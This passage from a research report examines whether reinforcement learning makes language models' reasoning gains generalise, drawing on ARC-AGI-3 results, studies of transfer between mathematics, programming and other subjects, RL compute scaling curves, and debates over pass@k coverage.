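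By September, GPT-6 Astra was doing something similar to Schema without the special software. It invented a compact notation for each game and recorded the positions of objects, the rules and the steps of its plan. On the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Writing down rules and checking them is a habit that a model could use on many problems besides games. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra learned this habit from general training or from thousands of games like these. OpenAI discussed memory in detail in its July post but not whether Sol had trained on such games, and ARC Prize's analysis of Astra doesn't settle the question either.

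### Transfer or targeting

According to a quotation posted on Hacker News, Chollet predicted when ARC-AGI-3 came out that models would master it in about a year, depending on how much developers "explicitly targeted" it. Models did so in under six months, which could mean that they were more general than Chollet thought or that developers targeted the games more than he expected.

For the fill-in view, the speed is the important fact. Most of the mechanics in the private games don't appear in the public ones, so a model couldn't pass by memorising solutions. Making games public wasn't enough either, because ARC Prize released preview games in July 2025 and the leading models still scored below 1% the following March. Another game provides similar evidence. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended,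 although the first Slay the Spire was already well known.

Defenders of the patch view can reply that o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 and failed ARC-AGI-2, and that models then improved at ARC-AGI-2 while failing ARC-AGI-3. Some models still show this gap. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 78.1% and 5.81%. The test setup may have lowered these models' ARC-AGI-3 scores, but GPT-6 Astra still scored 62.7% on the harder of the two setups. If a general improvement in reasoning had produced the high ARC-AGI-2 scores, it should have helped these models more on ARC-AGI-3's games. However, small models may just be worse at long tasks, and both of these did better on the games than the largest models had in March.

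Models' near-zero starting scores on each new version are weaker evidence than they look. ARC Prize sets out to make tests that are easy for people and hard for AI, so it releases a version only if models score poorly on it at first. The scores would start low on either view, as long as the designers could find any weakness at all. As with Google DeepMind's competition, it would be more informative to know how many designs ARC Prize rejected because models already solved them.

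In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, called the robustness of Astra's world models the key question and predicted many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize likewise notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which also makes them easy to use as RL environments.

Developers could settle much of the dispute by disclosing whether they trained their models on grid puzzles or games with hidden rules, and when they started. If GPT-6 Astra had no such training, its score would be the best evidence yet for the fill-in view. If it had a great deal, the result would show only that practice on many games helps with new games of the same kind. The open competition provides some of this information because the winners publish their systems. Frieder's entry for the games scored 75.56% on the public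 leaderboard without training on any test game, and it learned each one through notes and scripts it saved in files. But it runs on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which may already have been trained on similar puzzles or games.

Outsiders could also write games with hidden rules that use conversation or spreadsheets instead of coloured grids, keep them private, and give them to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra with the same memory settings. Astra should lose most of its advantage if it came only from practice on grid games, but keep it if it came from a general ability to discover rules.

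## Training on one kind of problem and testing on others

Nobody outside OpenAI knows which problems GPT-6 Astra was trained on before it mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games. Academic researchers can avoid this uncertainty by training an open-weight model on problems they choose and testing it before and after on other kinds of problems. The results don't fully support either view. Training on mathematics often changes how a model does on tasks that have little to do with mathematics, but sometimes for the worse. The effect depends largely on which methods the training rewards and whether the new task needs them.

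### Mathematics training and its side effects

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. One was Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, a base model. The other was Google's Gemma-3-12B, which Google had already trained to follow instructions. Both runs used GRPO for 200 steps, with 512 questions per step and 16 attempts at each. These are some of the scores, in percent:

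| Test | Subject | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| ACPBench | Actions and plans | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
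| ToolUse | Calling software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| HaluEval | Spotting false claims | 35.8 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 60.2 |

Cheng and colleagues used 14 tests outside mathematics, and the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of them. Some of the changes are small enough to be noise. The models' different starting points probably explain others, since Qwen had more to gain from any further training. On ACPBench, for instance, Qwen's score rose and Gemma's fell, leaving them about a point apart. Different starting points don't explain the results for tool use or graduate-level science, where the gap between the models widened.

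Only some of the losses are losses of reasoning. One ToolUse question asked for five facts about axolotls. Before training, Qwen made one correct request to the tool and stopped. After training, it made the same request but then invented further turns of the conversation and repeated the request, so it failed the question. In a HaluEval example, however, the trained model accepted the claim that the magazine First for Women started before Arthur's Magazine, although the background text dated Arthur's Magazine to the 1840s. The untrained model had rejected the claim, so this is a small new reasoning flaw, and it appeared in a model that had just become much better at mathematics.

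Neither view accounts for new flaws like this one. If training can create such flaws, counting only the old ones that disappear between two models will overstate the improvement.

Cheng and colleagues also trained both models to copy 40,000 worked solutions from a larger Qwen model, which lowered scores on more tests than reinforcement learning did. Qwen's AIME score rose to 63.0%, but its scores fell on ten of the 14 other tests, compared with six after reinforcement learning. Gemma's scores fell on all 14, compared with ten after reinforcement learning. This makes it more likely that reinforcement learning on the Alice riddle would have transferred better than Llama's imitation training did.

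Adding a second subject also helped. When Cheng and colleagues mixed 5,000 programming problems into Qwen's training, its AIME score rose to 46.2%, compared with 33.1% after training on mathematics alone. The model also did better at planning, though its ToolUse score fell slightly further.

### How training changes the choice of strategy

To find out what had changed, Cheng and colleagues compared 16 of Qwen's answers from before the mathematics training with 16 from after it, for each of 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming. They had GPT-5.6 describe the strategy in each answer and group the answers that shared one. For example, simplifying a formula and searching through every case would count as different strategies, but two versions of the same calculation would not.

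After training, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model's 16 answers used three strategies, while the trained model used binary search every time. Yet across all questions, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Training may not have created these strategies, because one that the original model used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers (0.95^16).

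Cheng and colleagues explain these changes with a mathematical model in which a language model first picks a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. Training changes how often it picks each strategy on the training problems. The change carries over to a new problem to the extent that the model represents the two problems in a similar way. With one training problem, the rule is

new probability ∝ old probability × (change factor)^similarity

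where the change factor is the number by which training has multiplied the strategy's probability on the training problem. The symbol ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1. With more training problems, there is one such factor for each, and they multiply together. If the similarity is zero, the new problem is unaffected.

Suppose a model facing a new problem picks strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that A and C work on the training problems but B doesn't.

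| Strategy | Before training | Partway through, similarity 0.5 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The middle column assumes a single training problem that started with the same three probabilities, on which training has so far cut B from 0.30 to 0.05. On that problem, the probabilities of A and C have each grown by a factor of 0.95/0.70, or 1.36, and B's has fallen to a sixth of its starting value. A similarity of 0.5 means taking the square roots of these factors before applying them to the new problem. In the limit, B's probability falls to zero and its share goes to A and C in their original proportions, so C ends at 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

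If the model always carries out its chosen strategy correctly, its success rate rises from 20% to 29% on new problems that need C and falls from 30% to zero on those that need B. The same training therefore reduces one weakness and creates another. Two models can also respond to this training in opposite ways, as Qwen and Gemma did, if they start with different probabilities or differ in which problems they treat as similar.

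The limit is stricter than this example suggests, because only the strategies with the most support survive. A strategy's support is the number of training problems it solves, with each problem weighted by its similarity to the new one. C survives because it ties with A, and it would disappear too if it failed on even one relevant problem that A solved.

Real training never gets that far, and the proof relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that all problems draw on the same fixed list of strategies, that the model's internal representation of each problem stays frozen, and that no training problem's representation overlaps with another's. It also assumes that training continues until nothing changes any more, with a near-zero KL penalty. Cheng and colleagues further assume that training leaves the model no better or worse at carrying out strategies on the new problem, which lets them turn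 the choice of strategy into a success rate. An actual run adjusts all the weights, including those that produce the representations, and this run stopped after 200 steps. Because the list of strategies is fixed, the theory can't be used to determine whether reinforcement learning ever produces new ones.

Still, the theory suggests that a flaw like the car wash error should become rarer, even if no one targets it, if enough training problems on other subjects reward checking what the goal requires. Mathematics problems rarely contain a false premise, however, so a model trained on them may learn to start calculating at once. This could explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro so often noticed the impossible requests in SaliTrap and then did the calculation anyway.

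### Solutions that disappear

Cheng and colleagues found a case that looks like strategy B. A programming question asks for the sum of the differences between every pair of numbers in a list of up to 100,000. Comparing the pairs one by one would take about five billion steps, but a program that sorts the list first can finish almost immediately. Before training, Qwen solved this question in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics and programming, it failed every attempt because its programs ran out of time. Yet its average score on the collection of programming questions that includes this one rose from 19.7% to 31.6%.

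In contrast, Qwen failed all 1,024 attempts at a question about switching on lamps, and the trained model got 74 right. Across all 377 questions, the trained model solved 12 that the original never did, but it never solved 22 that the original had solved at least once. Most of the increase in its average score therefore came from greater reliability on questions that both versions could solve.

Some of these changes are too small to interpret. After the mathematics training, Qwen could solve two fewer of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME within 1,024 attempts, and two more in the 2025 AIME. Three of those four changes depended on one to three correct answers. The gain on BoxNet, a task from the Reasoning Gym collection, is more convincing. Qwen had trained only on mathematics, but the share of BoxNet problems it could solve within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Gemma's rose from 16%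 to 30%, even though its score on a single attempt fell slightly.

### A method that fails to carry over

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, designed a task that let them see which method a model was using. The model receives the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, together with an output, and has to find several different inputs that produce it. Suppose the function replaces each digit with its difference from the next one, and the last digit with its difference from the first. If the output is 22, the two input digits must differ by 2, so 20, 31 and 42 are all correct. A model can work this out from the equation, which Pang and Wang call derivation. It can also use enumeration, guessing whole strings and checking each one, but this becomes hopeless as the strings get longer.

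They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 18 functions, with outputs of four to six digits and two solutions required, then tested it on six new functions under the same conditions. It got about 91% right. A separate model, which agreed with human labels on 96% of a sample, classified the trained model's reasoning as derivation in 85% of these cases.

Pang and Wang then made the test differ from the training in four ways. Asking for three to six solutions did little harm, and accuracy stayed above 80%. The model used derivation less than half of the time on the three harder changes, which were longer outputs, longer outputs combined with more solutions, and functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length. Its accuracy on the functions that change the length was 6%. In most of its failures, it kept guessing strings in a loop until it ran out of tokens.

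This is a clear case of a reasoning flaw, because the model had a method that would have helped and often didn't use it. The model may have chosen its method before studying the problem. Pang and Wang trained a simple classifier to predict the method from the model's internal activity. The classifier did better than chance at the first token of the chain of thought, before the model had analysed the function. This resembles Sotala's account of models that start from a stored template.

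### The remedy

Pang and Wang then replaced half of the training problems with problems based on functions that give a different output for every input. One such function reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit. Each new problem has only one solution, so the new problems look less like the test than the originals do, though they are no harder overall.

The remedy improved the model's choice of method more than its accuracy. Over three runs on the functions that change the length, the model used derivation in an average of 93% of its answers, up from 48%, while its accuracy rose from 5% to 22%. Both versions of the model did equally well on the familiar cases, so an ordinary test of the trained skill would not have detected the difference.

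This is plausibly a result of how GRPO works. When many inputs give the same output, a guess sometimes succeeds, and GRPO reinforces guessing. When only one five-digit input works, a random guess succeeds once in 100,000 times, so nearly all the reward goes to attempts that derive the answer. Pang and Wang show that, under ideal conditions, the credit for each token equals how much it raises the chance of eventual success. A step that solves an equation can rule out thousands of candidates, while a failed guess rules out only one. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, but with large enough groups its average update points in the same direction as one based on per-token credit.

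Other experiments support this explanation. Adding 18 more functions of the original kind, which gave the training just as much variety, didn't help. Cutting the limit on answer length from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000 made guessing less practical, and derivation became more common. But choosing the right method isn't enough. When three-quarters of the training problems had a single solution, the model used derivation most often, but it was less accurate than with an even mixture. It made more calculation errors and sometimes gave too few answers.

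These results count against the simple fill-in view, because training raised the model's score on the familiar task to 91%, yet the model still resorted to guessing when the task became harder. The results don't fit the simple patch view either, because the remedy used none of the functions that exposed the flaw, and training on more problems that resembled the test didn't help. A defender of the patch view could reply that the problems are closely related, since all involve reversing string functions, and that Pang and Wang chose the remedy deliberately.

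The middle possibility fits best if a family means problems that reward the same method. Pang and Wang predicted that single-solution problems would encourage derivation, so this is better evidence than a family identified afterwards. If families work this way, a developer could accidentally remove a flaw by training on problems that look nothing like those where it appears, or fail to remove it by training on thousands that look very similar.

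### What a model needs before reinforcement learning

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, also controlled the pretraining. They trained tiny models from scratch on generated word problems, so they knew everything each model had seen. They measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations a problem needed, and counted an answer as right only if every step was correct.

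Pretraining covered problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning on problems in that range made the models more reliable, but it didn't increase the share of problems they could solve at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128). Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations worked much better, because the models could occasionally solve them. It also improved results on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were not in the training set. The largest gain was 42 percentage points on pass@128. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations was less effective, as we would expect from GRPO.

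The gain on the longest problems shows that training on some problems can help a model solve harder ones, which must be true for the fill-in view to hold. But the harder problems here used the same kinds of operation as the training problems, in longer chains.

A second experiment varied the setting of the problems, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Pretraining covered one setting thoroughly but included only the simplest problems from another. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. The models failed to learn the less familiar setting when it made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1%, they learned to solve even 20-operation problems in that setting, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points.

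The models failed to learn this setting even though half of the reinforcement learning problems came from it. Aiming RLVR at a weakness may therefore achieve nothing if the model lacks the basic steps, and a developer would have to add material to an earlier stage of training. Models probably already have the knowledge they need to avoid most of the flaws in this report. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could explain how a car gets washed as soon as Jo asked, so its failure is more like the case with 1% exposure than the case with none.

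Zhang and colleagues also tried spending part of the compute on mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model predicts the text of problems like those it will soon attempt. Combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems, using the same total compute. So when a released model suddenly overcomes a weakness, reinforcement learning may not be the only cause.

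### Near and distant subjects

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, measured how far such gains spread. They compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning on 16 tests of mathematics, programming, law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the subjects they were trained on and lost 3.19 in the others.

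Results varied widely among the models. Eight got worse even in their own subject, and three that fell by 23 to 28 points in other subjects account for the whole average loss. The developers also used different data and settings, so Hu and colleagues ran their own experiment, training a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems from one subject at a time. Training on mathematics also improved programming but made the model worse at the group of law, finance and medicine questions. Training on that group improved mathematics but, oddly, made the model worse at the group itself.

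Hu and colleagues conclude that gains spread between subjects with similar patterns of reasoning. They found transfer between mathematics and programming, as Cheng and colleagues did. But the small model had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, so it may have picked up the most transferable habits before the experiment. When Hu and colleagues instead trained a Llama model on mathematics, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, so training on one subject does not always lead to poor results in others.

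Distance can also matter within a subject. Sun, Hu and colleagues, in *OMEGA*, divide generalisation in mathematics into three kinds:

- **Exploratory** generalisation applies a known method to a harder case. A model trains on counting rectangles inside an octagon and then has to count them inside a 12-sided figure.
- **Compositional** generalisation combines skills that the model learned separately, such as finding common divisors of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials.
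- **Transformative** generalisation requires a different approach, because the practised one no longer works well.

In one transformative example, the model trains on counting five-letter words made from a limited supply of letters, where listing the cases works. In the test, it must count n-letter words made from n − 1 copies each of three different letters. It is quicker to count all 3^n possible words and subtract the three that repeat one letter n times, which gives 3^n − 3.

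In a summary also titled *OMEGA*, Dziri (2025) reports that training 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on 1,000 problems for each setting raised scores by an average of 38 points on familiar problems and 19 on harder versions of them. Training on separate skills did little to help the models combine them, and success on the transformative problems stayed near zero. Training on the first four levels of difficulty also brought little improvement on the fifth.

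Many of the failures in this report are closer to the last two kinds. The car wash question requires a model to drop the usual comparison of walking and driving, and Sotala's fiction examples require it to drop the usual story. Steady improvement on longer versions of practised problems would therefore be weak evidence that those flaws are shrinking. Sun and colleagues accept that targeted data could patch many of the failures they found, but worry that this would hide deeper weaknesses.

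### How far these results apply to frontier models

All of these experiments are small. The largest model that any of these teams trained has 14 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues' models have 100 million. Cheng and colleagues' training involved about 1.6 million attempts at problems, and Pang and Wang's involved about 51,000. The training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a far larger model, involved about 5.3 million attempts in early 2025, and the leading companies have greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning since then.

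Larger models may transfer what they learn more easily. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, on questions about cause and effect. The questions asked what an observation implies, what would follow from an intervention, or what would have happened if something had been different. The performance gap between a model trained on the tested type of question and one trained on another type generally narrowed as the models got bigger. The smallest model gained little from the training and stopped working through the steps. Hu and colleagues found the reverse, that larger models gained more in the subject they were trained on than in other subjects. But they compared distant subjects across a mixed group of models, whereas Lu and colleagues compared closely related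 types of question within one model family. Size could help models transfer what they learn to similar problems but help much less with distant ones.

The exact figures are therefore a poor guide to frontier training. The 1% threshold, for example, comes from a pretraining set of ten billion tokens, where 1% is about 100 million. Zhang and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether the share or the absolute amount matters, and for a model trained on trillions of tokens, 1% would be more than ten billion. OMEGA's near-zero result on transformative problems also no longer describes models in general, since the strongest ones have now settled open problems that had defeated every familiar approach.

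The collapse Pang and Wang found also depended on their choice of model. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 27.1% on the familiar task after training, which they considered too weak to be informative. A newer Qwen model reached 97.8% after just 20 steps, which left too little to learn, so they kept a model that fell between the two. The newer Qwen model might have used derivation on every test, or it might have shown the same weakness only on a harder task.

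The basic mechanism is more likely to carry over, because it comes from the algorithm. At any scale, GRPO reinforces whatever earned reward on the training problems, and a high score on those problems doesn't show that the model will use the same method elsewhere. Frontier developers train on many more subjects at once, so a useful method has more chances to earn reward, and fewer strategies should disappear for lack of use. Qwen's mathematics benefited from 5,000 programming problems, which is some evidence for this. But broader training doesn't prevent every loss, since Qwen lost the sorting solution under the same mixed training.

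Training's effects on other kinds of problems are also harder to predict than its effect on the kind being trained. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to Qwen's scores over the first 200 steps and then continued training to step 350. The curves predicted later mathematics scores well but were less reliable for programming and planning.

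## More compute on the same training problems

Cheng and colleagues' curves covered 350 training steps on one model. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted curves to far longer runs and could predict the second half of a run from the first. Performance rises smoothly and predictably as developers add compute, but this supports the fill-in view less than it first appears to, because the curves track an average over problems much like those in the training set. A flaw that is rare in that set barely affects the average, and one outside the set doesn't affect it at all.

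### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip. Their largest run took 100,000 of these on a model with 8 billion parameters. They put DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at about the same number of hours, on an older chip. They trained on about 52,000 mathematics problems and kept 1,000 similar ones for testing. Adding compute meant going through the same training problems again. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times, and the share of correct answers gave one point on the curve:

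R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent so far, R is the success rate at that point, and R0 is the success rate at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches as compute grows. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose R0 is 0.2, A is 0.6 and B is 1. At Cmid the fraction Cmid/C equals 1, so the score is 0.2 + 0.4/2, or 0.40. With ten times as much compute it is 0.2 + 0.4/1.1, or about 0.56, and with a hundred times as much it is 0.2 + 0.4/1.01, or about 0.60. The first tenfold increase therefore adds 16 percentage points and the second only three. The other columns change one number each:

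| Compute | A = 0.6, B = 1 | A = 0.6, B = 2 | A = 0.7, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cmid / 10 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Cmid | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 10 × Cmid | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 100 × Cmid | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

A is the model's ceiling, and a higher B means the model gets there with less compute. If the curve is right, adding compute can't take a given model past A with the same data and method.

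Several choices raised the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A different loss function (the formula that turns rewards into changes to the weights), larger batches, a longer limit on answers and a bigger model also helped. The bigger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Other choices, such as how to scale the advantages and how to keep the chips in use, mostly affected speed. But the division isn't sharp, because when Khatri and colleagues started from their finished recipe and undid one choice at a time, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed.

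Scores on the 2024 AIME rose along with the score on the 1,000 held-back problems, so the gains extended to problems from another source, though still in mathematics. With small batches, however, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the held-back score kept rising, so a developer who tracked only the held-back score would have missed the plateau.

### What the average can hide

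If ten of the 1,000 test problems belong to a category that the model always gets wrong, the total score in the worked example can still rise from 0.20 to 0.60, provided the score on the other 990 rises from 0.202 to 0.606. If the model had done as well on the failed category as on the rest, the final score would have been 0.606, which is 0.6 percentage points higher. Khatri and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by more than that, about two points in either direction. The curve would therefore look normal, and its predictions would be just as accurate, even if the model never learned to solve any problem in that category.

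A ceiling of 0.6 is also ambiguous, since a model with fixed gaps and one that is merely unreliable can have the same average.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found that a skill disappeared while the overall trend stayed smooth. They trained small networks, not language models, on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They compared the trained networks' scores on the same levels and rated each network with a version of Elo, the chess rating system. Formulas fitted to small runs predicted these ratings well at ten times the compute, but at a hundred times the compute they overestimated win rates by about 11 percentage points. The games' own scores were much harder to predict, so the smoothness of the trend depended partly on the choice of measure.

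In Craftax, a player normally has to defeat eight enemies to open the door to the next level, but the first door is always open. Fighting on the first level still earns a reward, and the networks learned to fight before they learned to reach the door. Once they could reach it, they stopped fighting. Around that point a smaller network overtook a larger one for a while, although the long-term trend favoured larger networks. Zheng and colleagues suspect that one source of reward had suppressed learning from another, an effect that earlier researchers named ray interference. Their counts of the players' achievements fit this explanation. They argue that scaling laws won't exist for every RL environment.

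The parallel is loose, because a network that learns one game from scratch has far fewer skills than a language model. But Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model also lost a working solution while its average score rose. Finding out whether reasoning flaws shrink with compute therefore requires tracking each category of flaw rather than relying on the average score.

### Ord's estimate of the cost

Even on the kinds of problem a model practises, improvement may take a lot of compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared using more compute for reinforcement learning with using more for inference, which means letting the finished model think for longer. He estimated that developers need about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute.

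The estimate comes from charts that OpenAI published when it launched o1 and o3. The o1 charts plot AIME scores against compute on a logarithmic scale. Increasing inference compute a hundredfold raised o1's score from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in training compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord read the training line as half as steep, so a gain that takes 100 times more inference compute would take 10,000 times more training compute. On the o3 chart, a 10,000-fold increase in training compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

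Small errors in reading such charts can change the result a lot. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a gain of 60 points takes about 4,300 times more compute, while the o3 chart gives about 7,400. Ord's 10,000 is a round figure on the high side, but training is the more compute-intensive route at any of these figures.

Developers could afford large increases in reinforcement learning because they started with so little. In Ord's illustration, if reinforcement learning begins at 1% of the cost of pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total bill by only 9%. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4's reinforcement learning had already used as much compute as its pretraining. At that level, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Writing in November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning from scaling up reinforcement learning. After that, gains from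 compute would have to come mainly from longer chains of thought, which users pay for each time they use the model.

One reader of the forum version of *How well does RL scale* (2025) objected that the comparison misses the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to reach abilities that the earlier model could not reach with any amount of extra thinking. Ord agreed that training lets a model make good use of longer chains of thought, but replied that his point was that developers then have to pay for both the training and the longer chains.

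Another reader suspected that the shallow slope was partly temporary, because developers had increased compute faster than the supply of good training problems, which was harder to increase. Better data should then make the curve steeper. The same reader also pointed to the growing length of the answers, and Ord calculated how much of the shallow slope this could explain. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's chains of thought grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the compute per step also grows in proportion to the length of the chains, ten times as many steps use a hundred times as much compute, which by itself would halve the slope.

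Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) called the data thin and noted that Khatri and colleagues' recipe improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, though at much smaller scales than o1 and o3. It also reported that the cost of scoring 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, fell by about two-thirds between April and December 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to reach that score, down from about 43 million for o4-mini, but each token had a higher price.

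Progress since then has been fast. OpenAI's best score on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup rose by 55 points in about two months of 2026, and the tasks that models can complete kept getting longer, according to measurements by the evaluation organisation METR. This is compatible with Ord's view, because he predicted that compute would contribute less and left open how quickly AI would improve overall. But GPT-6 Astra counts against the idea that most further gains need longer reasoning, because it hardly needed extended reasoning on the ARC-AGI-3 games once it kept its memory between moves.

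Developers rarely disclose how much reinforcement learning compute a model received, so outsiders can't place the 2026 models on Ord's line. I think better methods and a wider range of problems explain more of the progress than additional training on the same problems does. If raising scores from 20% to 80% takes thousands of times more compute even in competition mathematics, which developers train on heavily, then more compute alone probably won't quickly fix flaws that nobody trains on.

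### New solutions or more frequent old ones

Researchers also disagree about whether the extra training teaches a model to solve problems that were out of reach or only makes it produce more often the right answers it already gave occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing pass@k scores. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They used other models for programming and for problems with pictures.

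The trained models scored higher at pass@1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version at pass@128. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems within 1,024 attempts. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

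In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained the same Qwen model for up to 450 steps on 2,000 problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. These are the scores in percent:

| | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
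| 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps helped almost equally on the training problems and on new ones. The next 300 added 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the new ones, and the share of new problems that the model could solve at all fell by 4.4 points. The extra compute mostly taught the model the 2,000 problems it was training on. Khatri and colleagues' model kept improving on unseen problems for much longer, perhaps because it had about 26 times as many training problems.

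Lucky guesses inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME problems that were easy to guess, then read each model's chains of thought for the hardest ones it had solved. At least one solution was valid in five of the six clear cases for the base model and in four of six for the trained model. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, because a random program almost never passes every test.

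In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models on school mathematics with GRPO and took 64 answers to each question. On new problems, the largest improvement, about 35 points, was on those the model had solved around 60% of the time before training. It solved no new problem that it had been unable to solve before. Training reduced elementary mistakes, such as contradictions and false basic facts, but had little effect on errors in high-school mathematics. Some of the original mistakes depended on irrelevant wording. In one problem, the model's chance of success depended on whether it had written "unit" or "block".

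Those elementary mistakes are close to what this report calls reasoning flaws, and a model can usually already produce the right answer to a simple question. GPT-5, for example, answered the car wash question correctly seven times out of ten. Reinforcement learning is good at making such answers more consistent when some training problem rewards them. Yue and colleagues' result is therefore a more serious obstacle to discovering new mathematics than to repairing simple flaws. The four lost AIME problems are more worrying, because they suggest that longer training can also remove an approach that a model will need for other problems.

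### Replies from longer training

One objection is that Yue and colleagues' models had received little training compared with commercial ones. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity* thought the result failed "the sniff test" given what commercial models can do. Another answered that companies' reasoning models also learn by imitation, so their abilities needn't come from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 should be compared with R1-Zero, which had no imitation stage, rather than with R1. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would let a model overtake its base model.

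Two projects suggest that longer training can improve reasoning. According to Khatri and colleagues, ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, and the model found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports gains of 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles from prolonged training of a model of the same size. But both projects trained on a mixture of tasks, so the variety of tasks may matter as much as the length of training.

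*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% after training appeared to have levelled off, so an apparent plateau may not be the limit. It also examines 29 school word problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Training had made the right answers more common, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

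The largest increase in coverage came from changing the training method rather than adding compute. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary RLVR lowered the models' average pass@256 by half a point. In another method, the researchers first gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the ones it could barely solve or just failed to solve. They then gave the model worked solutions to 20 of these problems and resumed reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. After three such rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models.

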